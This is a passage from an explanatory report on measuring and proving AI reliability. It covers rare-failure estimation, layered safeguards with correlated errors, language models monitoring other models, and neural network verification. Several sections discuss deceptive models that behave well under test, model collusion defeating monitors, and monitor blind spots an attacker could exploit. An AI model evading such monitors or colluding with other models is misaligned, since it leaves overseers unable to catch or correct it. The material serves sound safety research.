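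Text is difficult to alter slightly, so Parulekar and Liu altered activations instead. They fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to real activations, and used it to decide which alterations were plausible. This adds two sources of error, because the fitted distribution may be wrong in its far tail and the process may reach activations that no actual text produces.

In the comparison, importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Recombining parts gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

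Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. The best method depended on that choice. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination scored best because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer worried about catastrophe should prefer overestimates, but nothing guarantees that recombination will also overestimate for another model.

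Even the true rates were uncertain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four failures, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their method is a diagnostic tool and does not certify safety.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Developers often want to know how much worse a system will behave when millions of people use it than it did when a few hundred tested it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate this from the test queries most likely to produce bad behaviour. For each query, they measure the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the behaviour. A query can have a *p* of one in 3,000 even if it has never produced a bad answer.

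They found that the worst queries often follow a regular pattern. If *p*(*n*) is the probability for the worst query in *n*, then

−ln *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants. The method estimates these constants from the ten worst queries in the test and extends the curve to larger *n*. Here is an invented example in which −ln *p* halves with every tenfold increase in queries. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the others are forecasts.

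| Worst query in | −ln *p* | Probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

The model looks safe in the test, but someone who sends 100,000 similar queries will probably find one that elicits unsafe behavior about one in every seven times it is sent.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were far larger. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of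 magnitude. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments counted only one exact sentence as a failure, because its probability can be computed quickly. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, any answer containing a key word counted as a failure, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model may behave differently when it can actually do those things.

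The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the tests, while going from a thousand test queries to a trillion uses would require nine. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to much larger deployments, since that only requires continuing the fitted line. Butler and Finelli's forecasts for repaired software depended on a similar extrapolation. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a regular tail, but it applies to queries that all come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift or attackers who adapt to the model.

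Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and reported reliable results. But they divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so almost every "unseen" query was a rewording of one in the test. Real users will also make requests that nobody thought to test.

### Calculating a rate from the weights

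Every method so far runs the model and observes its behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to calculate failure rates from the network's weights without running it on any inputs. For example, if a unit replaces negative numbers with zero and its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1 ÷ √(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the unit's outputs over random inputs would only approximate this value.

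*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026; a different Wu) extended this idea to whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of the kind described at the start. The method first describes the inputs as a bell curve, then calculates how each layer changes that description. The description consists of averages, how pairs of units vary together, and further quantities called cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate answer if the network is wide enough.

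On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, estimating probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. It outperformed every alternative tested for probabilities down to nearly two in 100 million.

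But these networks had random weights, as a network does before training. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make specific higher-order departures from a bell curve important, and the method doesn't track those. The most detailed version also did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers, at the width tested. According to the center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, even matching random sampling on one with 432 parameters, where the largest language models have many billions, would be a major research breakthrough.

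The Alignment Research Center (ARC) persists because a deceptive system might behave well on every input anyone tries. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, describes ARC's rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Estimates that follow this rule still depend on unproved assumptions. For example, one can estimate that half of the numbers up to a billion have an even number of prime factors by assuming that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of them, and that the results for different numbers are independent. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. ARC similarly treats quantities in a network as unrelated unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. Proving a bound on the failure rate would also require a limit on the error from each such assumption.

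The same account lists large gaps in the programme. Nobody has a good way to identify the structure that training adds to a network, and ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example. The programme would also need a mathematical description of real users' inputs and a precise definition of good and bad outcomes. Someone could disguise a network's workings so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the finished weights would succeed. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

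### Training against an estimate

An estimate with no proved bound can still help a developer make a model safer. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a dangerous event that never occurs in the training examples. But if an estimate of the event's probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can adjust the weights to reduce the estimate.

Training a model to lower its estimated failure rate, when the estimate comes from importance sampling, amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. Developers already do this and call it adversarial training. Activation extrapolation and calculation from the weights could go further, because neither requires finding such an input first. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, training a small network to imitate a larger random one using only calculated estimates of the error. It worked, though slightly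 less efficiently than ordinary training. They did not test whether such training reduces the rate of rare failures.

Training a network to lower its estimated failure rate also makes the estimate less trustworthy. Because the estimator has errors, training may change the weights in ways that lower the estimated rate while the true rate stays the same. ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate under this kind of training, but doesn't have one for trained networks. Until somebody does, a developer who reduces a failure rate with one method should measure the result with another.

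## Combining several imperfect safeguards

A developer who can show only a few nines for any one safeguard can use several, so that a failure does harm only if all of them miss it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, has a second model check each answer, and has a third review each account's activity. If each layer misses one dangerous case in a thousand and the misses are unrelated, all three miss the same case with a probability of

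0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹.

By the rule of three, about 3,000 failure-free test cases can support a miss rate of one in a thousand for each layer, while testing directly for nine nines of reliability takes three billion. Combining separately tested layers is the most common reply to the objection that tests cannot show enough nines. It works only if the misses are independent, meaning that a case that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

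### One cause that defeats every layer

If a house has three smoke alarms that each stay silent in one fire in a thousand, and their failures are independent, all three stay silent in one fire in a billion. But if the alarms run on the same electrical circuit, and that circuit is dead in one fire in 10,000, all three stay silent in about one fire in 10,000. The dead circuit is a common-cause failure, a single fault or circumstance that defeats several safeguards at once.

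Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for the safeguards around generative AI, gives a general formula. Let *γ* be the highest probability of a common cause, and let *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and so on be the highest miss rates of the layers when that cause is absent. If the layers are then independent, the probability that all of them miss is at most

*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *ε*₁*ε*₂*ε*₃….

The table shows how many nines this bound supports for three equally good layers.

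| Each layer misses | No common cause | *γ* = 1 in 1 million | *γ* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Making every layer a hundred times better adds six nines of reliability in the first column and none in the last. Once *γ* exceeds the target, neither better layers nor more layers of the same sort can bring the bound below the target, so the developer has to reduce *γ* itself. The bound is pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that the common cause defeats every layer completely. A developer who can show that one layer still catches half the cases when the common cause occurs can halve the first term.

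If dangerous requests arrive evenly through the year, all three layers need to be down together for only 53 minutes a year to produce a *γ* of one in 10,000. Three billion test cases run in a single night would probably miss such an outage, because the whole night counts as one trial of whether the layers are down together.

Eslamimehr also gives a bound that needs no assumption about independence: all the layers together miss no more often than the best one does. In the chatbot example that is three nines, so the other six come from the assumption. Even a weak link between layers uses up most of them. For two layers whose misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both miss is

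*ε*₁*ε*₂ + *ρ*√(*ε*₁(1 − *ε*₁)*ε*₂(1 − *ε*₂)).

Two independent layers that each miss one case in a thousand will both miss only one case in a million. If their misses have a correlation of 0.01, both miss about one case in 100,000, and with a correlation of 0.1, about one in 10,000.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run a second, this is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, they can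 say only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) used 27 versions of one program to test the assumption that separately prepared versions fail independently. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions ran on a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07% of them. If failures were independent, two average versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were much more frequent than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

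The programmers hadn't copied from one another. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures to common design strategies, similar habits of reasoning and ambiguities that different people resolved in the same way. The experiment shows that multiplying the versions' individual failure probabilities doesn't reliably give the probability that they fail together, but it leaves open how much redundancy still helps. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can be usefully more reliable than one even when their failures are not independent.

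Butler and Finelli go further and argue that no experiment could confirm independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, the voted system would fail at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If joint failures actually occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 300 times as often, a year of testing would still show none 92% of the time, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. An experiment can show that unreliable programs do not fail independently, because their joint failures are frequent enough to count. But if it finds that they do, applying that result to very reliable programs is extrapolation.

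The same difficulty arises with the chatbot's three layers. To show with 95% confidence that the second layer misses fewer than one in a thousand of the cases that got past the first, the developer needs 3,000 such cases. The first layer lets through one in a thousand, so collecting them takes three million tests. Showing the same for the third layer takes 3,000 cases that got past both of the others, and therefore three billion tests. A direct test of nine nines requires the same number, so confirming independence by experiment doesn't reduce the number of tests. For short queries, three billion tests may be feasible, but then the developer can measure the layers together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. For an agent that works for a week at a time, neither approach is practical.

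### How often language models make the same mistakes

In many proposed safeguards, one language model checks another. Copies of the same model share their blind spots, so developers might hope that models from different companies are more independent. Several research groups have measured how independent such models are.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture.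 It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different companies, so as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Two models giving the same wrong answer matters most when one judges the other's work, because the judge then accepts the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that each judge they tried overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. When each layer can raise an alarm separately, the reliability of the whole system depends on how often all the layers are wrong at once.

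*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that all 15 of its models failed on 1.6% of the questions, or one in 62. If 15 models were each wrong half the time and failed independently, they would all miss the same question only once in about 33,000. Some of the 1.6% may have a faulty official answer, but a safeguard can have a faulty specification too. A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time. Models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

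Language models also make correlated errors when forecasting real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though those figures come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Even so, the paper concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one.

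Some pairs of models are more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to identify these pairs from the models' answers. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together. If the program saves a lot of space, the answers share patterns. They then corrected for similarities that remain when the characters are shuffled, and compared the results with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

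Tieman and Markou's measure of shared errors is zero when two models' errors coincide as often as chance predicts and one when they coincide as often as possible. It fell from 0.167 for the least diverse fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the most diverse fifth. How much the answers differed in meaning had almost no effect. If joint failures fell in the same proportion, choosing the most diverse pairs would add about 0.3 nines of reliability. They have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable. Their correction for chance also gives less weight to wrong answers that most models tend to give, which are the most dangerous for a stack of safeguards.

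All these measurements come from questions that models often get wrong. They refute the assumption that models from different companies err independently, but they can't establish the correlation between the errors of two safety monitors that each miss one case in a thousand.

### The case for layers

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak argues that AI safety, like computer security, needs defence in depth rather than one brilliant idea. This means several kinds of protection at every stage, from training to monitoring after release. He also wants developers to be able to reach any number of nines of reliability by spending correspondingly more resources, though he admits, "We don't know how to do this today."

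Running an imperfect monitor repeatedly can make random misses rare, but it doesn't remove blind spots. Suppose a monitor misses a dangerous action 10% of the time at random. If the developer runs it nine times and stops the action when any run flags it, the miss rate falls to one in a billion, and each further run cuts it by another factor of ten. But if one dangerous action in 10,000 is of a kind the monitor never detects, the system catches at most 99.99% of dangerous actions, however often the monitor runs. Longer reasoning or better tools might remove some of those blind spots.

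Running a monitor repeatedly also multiplies false alarms. A monitor that wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand on each run would block nearly 1% of them over nine independent runs. Barak's preference for detection helps because a flag that prompts an investigation doesn't have to interrupt the user, so a developer can use a much more sensitive monitor.

Detection also gives the defender many chances. An attacker who needs 100 preparatory queries, each with a 5% chance of raising a flag, would go unnoticed only 0.6% of the time. This again assumes that the queries are independent. If the monitor can't recognise that sort of preparation, 100 queries are no more likely to raise a flag than one.

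In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak writes that developers can use models to monitor other models because models don't show much scheming or collusion. He calls this perhaps the best news on AI safety so far, but thinks AI remains far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require. If models did begin to collude, every safeguard that relies on language models could fail for the same reason.

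This is a good argument for safeguards that differ in kind. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense" against a misaligned model, including audits of its internal workings, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. These methods use different evidence, so a mistake in one need not recur in the others. Butler and Finelli accept that physical faults are independent in computers with separate casings and power supplies, because engineers can point to a physical reason. There is a similar reason to expect a bank's limit on transfer size to work independently of its language models, because ordinary code enforces the limit. A misunderstanding shared by all the models doesn't change it, and code that simple may even be provably correct.

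### Evidence of diversity

An assessor should ask for joint results as well as a miss rate for each layer. A working system often stops at the first layer that catches a case, so its ordinary records contain little evidence of what the later layers would have done. In tests, the developer should run every case through every layer and report how many of the cases missed by one layer were also missed by the next. If each of two layers misses one case in a thousand overall, but the second misses one in ten of those that got past the first, the two together have four nines of reliability instead of the six they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* offers a method for comparing failures this way in generated code and tests it on twelve models and 224 problems.

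The developer should also list everything the layers share. Eslamimehr writes that layers can fail together because they share training data, underlying models, policy categories or infrastructure. The list should include people, since a reviewer who relies on a summary written by the model under review is not an independent check. Different brand names are weak evidence that models differ, as the models from Google and Writer showed. Tieman and Markou's method can detect suspiciously similar models without access to their weights, but a good score provides little evidence about rare failures.

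Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define a technique's failure modes as conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. A developer could list these conditions in a table, with a row for each condition and a column for each safeguard. A condition in which every safeguard may fail is a common cause, and the developer should estimate how often it occurs. Eslamimehr proposes estimating *γ* from exercises in which testers attack the system or change its operating conditions. Records of past outages and faulty updates would also help, although neither the exercises nor the records can reveal a common cause that nobody has encountered or imagined.

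Without such evidence, an assessor should credit a stack of safeguards with no more nines than its best layer has. If the evidence exists, the estimate of *γ* limits the credit instead. For layers that all depend on language models, an assessor could set *γ* no lower than one failure in 10,000 demands, the British nuclear minimum. The assessor would then credit three such layers with at most four nines, and a developer who claimed nine nines would have to add a different kind of safeguard.

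## Proving properties of a trained network

Proving a property of a neural network is much harder than proving that the code that caps bank transfers is correct, but researchers have done this for some networks. Their proofs cover every input in a stated range.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. Given a network *Φ*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that

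*Φ*(*x*) is outside *S* for every *x* in *X*.

For example, *X* might contain every image made by changing the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a stop sign by at most 1%, and *S* might contain every output that ranks some other sign first. A verifier is *sound* if everything it certifies is true, and *complete* if it can certify every true claim of this form. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", but it is still useful because it never gives false assurance.

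### Bounds worked by hand

The simplest sound method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose a tiny network compares two thermometers whose readings, *a* and *b*, lie between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units compute

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*),

and its output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.2.

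1. The difference *a* − *b* is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. The same goes for *b* − *a*.
2. Replacing negative values with zero puts *h*₁ and *h*₂ between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum *y* is therefore between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The output is the distance between the readings, so it never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because it adds two worst cases that can't occur together. *h*₁ reaches 1 only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and *h*₂ only when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. In a deeper network, later layers start from ranges that are already too wide. If every layer doubled the width, as here, ten layers would make the final range about a thousand times too wide.

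Splitting the inputs into smaller boxes tightens the bound. If *a* is at most 0.5, then *a* − *b* is at most 0.5 and *b* − *a* at most 1, so *y* is at most 1.5. Splitting *b* the same way gives four boxes. When both readings are low, neither difference exceeds 0.5, so *y* is at most 1. When *a* is low and *b* is high, *a* − *b* is never positive, so *h*₁ is zero and *y* is again at most 1. The other two boxes are mirror images of these.

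| Boxes | Proved upper limit on *y* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 |

The four boxes cover every possible pair of readings, so the claim is proved. But a small colour picture has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for such networks usually split on hidden units instead. In the example, either *a* is at least *b*, which makes *h*₂ zero and *y* = *a* − *b*, or *b* is at least *a*. Both cases give a limit of 1.

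Better bookkeeping can make splitting unnecessary. A zonotope, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it, is a set of points that one reaches by starting at a centre and moving a limited distance along each of several directions. Quantities that share a direction move together, so the method keeps track of the fact that *b* − *a* is exactly the negative of *a* − *b*. Write *z* for *a* − *b*. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) lies between *z*/2 and *z*/2 + 1/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

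*z*/2 − *z*/2 ≤ *y* ≤ (*z*/2 + 1/2) + (−*z*/2 + 1/2),

or 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 1, which is the exact answer. In larger networks these bounds loosen too, though more slowly than plain intervals, and the leading tools combine bounds of this kind with splitting.

### Exact solving

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that gives exact answers. It treats a network as a set of linear equations and, for each hidden unit, a rule that the unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. It then searches for an input in *X* whose output is in *S*. It starts with numbers that satisfy the equations but may break some rules, and adjusts them to fix the broken rules one at a time. It splits a unit into its positive and negative cases only when repairs to that unit keep failing. If no case has a solution, the property is proved.

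Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes each network as having 300 hidden units in six layers, five inputs for the state of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit. The property covers a whole region of flight situations, not just small changes to one.

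The original calculations took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, which are specific situations in which a network violates the property. The winning tool often took about two seconds.

Exact solving remains hard in the worst case because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has yes-or-no variables and many conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Write yes as 1 and no as 0. A hidden unit that computes

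max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*)

outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. With one such unit for each condition, the units add up to zero exactly when every condition holds. Further units can check that the inputs really are 0 or 1, because *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1) is zero at those two values and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether both totals are ever zero at once has therefore found out whether the puzzle has a solution.

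Puzzles of this type, called 3-SAT, are among the standard hard problems of computer science, so exact verification is at least as hard. It also belongs to the class called NP, because anyone who is told which units are positive in a counterexample can confirm it quickly, and this makes it NP-complete. With every known method, the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case, and a network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of positive and negative units. This limits only speed, since an exact solver with unlimited time always finishes on a network of this kind, which is not true of programs in general.

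Practical problems are often easier than the worst case. The competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### What the best tools can prove

VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, runs every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the main track had 13 tools and 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its makers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

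The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on a selection of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys a rule across a region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifiers of encoded sentences | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
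| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after changes to pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign readers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after changes to pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes to pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. Some of its 18 properties allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since no tool proved anything about traffic-sign networks a hundredth of that size. Difficulty depends more on how wide the range of inputs is, how many units could be either positive or negative within that range, and whether training made the network easy to bound.

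Some developers train networks to make proofs easier, but the results are far from high reliability. One such network, which sorts pictures into ten kinds of object, classified 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the network stays correct after any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and was proved correct under such changes for 35.5% of the pictures. The two proved shares are equivalent to about 0.5 and 0.2 nines of reliability. Each proof is conclusive for its own picture, but the share of future pictures that will have such a proof is estimated from samples, and that estimate is subject to distribution shift like any other test result.

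The tools also make mistakes. Judges found that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, many because of a last-minute bug. The winner gave one in 3,165, which is 3.5 nines of reliability, but its true error rate may be higher because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. If a tool wrongly claims a proof, the judges find out only if another tool produces a counterexample or the problem's designers planted one. A longer-term goal is to make every tool output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

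### Transformers and language models

Language models use a design called the transformer, in which a step called attention sets how much each part of the text influences every other part. Attention multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input and passes the results through exponentials, so it isn't made of the simple two-case units in the thermometer example. Researchers are still working on ways to bound it tightly, including in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

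The competition's vision transformers are correspondingly small, with two or three layers. Their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify, and the networks label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its perfect score deserves little weight.

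Text inputs also make verification difficult because they consist of separate tokens rather than continuous ranges. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every possible string. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. A proof about all strings therefore has to use some structure in the set of inputs or in the model.

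Researchers often avoid this problem by considering small changes to the numbers that encode a text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) took this approach with the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2, testing whether its most likely next token stays the same. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. Some certificates at that setting were wrong, so the paper applied a larger safety factor, which cut the figure to 40%. With the larger factor, random sampling and deliberate attacks found no wrong certificates among 150 samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model, each tested with three sizes of change. By the rule of three, 150 successes are still consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. Because the safety factor was increased in response to observed errors, the result is at best a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

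Frontier models are far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over 1,200 times as many as VGGNet16. The open-weight model Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025, 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish parameter counts. Verifiers would have to improve enormously to handle models this large, and their users would still need a property worth proving.

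### Randomised smoothing

One method does work on large networks, because it only has to run them. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, a developer adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* in each pixel, and the winning label appears with probability *p*, then no change to the picture smaller than

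*R* = *σ* × *Φ*⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Here *Φ*⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share *p* of its area, and *R* is the straight-line distance between two pictures when each pixel value counts as a coordinate. If 97.7% of noisy copies get the same label, *R* is 2*σ*.

The formula is a theorem, but the developer has to estimate *p* by sampling, which makes the certificate statistical. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 copies that all get the same label, and gives a radius of 3.1*σ*. A radius of 6*σ* requires showing that *p* is at least 99.9999999%, which takes about three billion copies of a single picture.

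These samples avoid the main weakness of ordinary tests, however, because the developer generates the noise and so knows they come from the right distribution. Cutting the chance of a false certificate from 5% to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many copies. But the certificate covers only small changes to one picture. It also applies to the vote rather than to the original network, so the deployed system has to classify many noisy copies before each answer.

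### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Interval methods treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. A verifier might do better if it used knowledge of the algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach to verification on a very simple transformer.

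Researchers trained 151 copies of the network, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all inputs. The researchers found that the networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, then copied the number that received the most. The order of the numbers made almost no difference.

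They turned this explanation into 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on accuracy. In the longest proof, a computer runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and covers every input by examining only sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs replace the network's tables of weights with simple approximations and bound the resulting error. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

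| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 3.1 |
| Examine sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 1.3 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 0.5 |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% | 0.4 |
| Simplify using only a standard matrix decomposition | 4 million | 0.0003% | 0.0 |

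The second proof is four million times shorter than the first, but its guarantee is 1.8 nines weaker. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that explanations closer to what the network actually does gave tighter bounds.

The obstacle was the small, patternless numbers left in each network after the researchers removed the structure they understood. These numbers do little harm in practice because they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. The worst cases compound over successive parts of a network until the proved accuracy is worthless, as in the last row of the table. Treating the leftover numbers as random avoids this problem, but the result is an estimate rather than a proof.

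*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that researchers have since published follow-ups. It treats the method mainly as a way to score explanations, since a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter bound. That is useful, but more modest than certifying powerful AI. If compact proofs did work on large models, they would be especially valuable for catastrophic risk. Because they bound an average over a stated distribution of inputs, they could in principle prove a failure rate of one in a billion without a billion trials. So far the method has shown this kind of saving only on toy networks, and the guarantees lost most of their nines of reliability.

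### Small changes to an input and large harms

Almost all the properties checked in the competition are far from "this system will not cause a catastrophe". A proof that a label doesn't change does not show that the label is right, so a network that called every road sign a stop sign would pass every such check. Avoiding catastrophe also depends on more than the network's output, since the same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless with one reader and dangerous with another.

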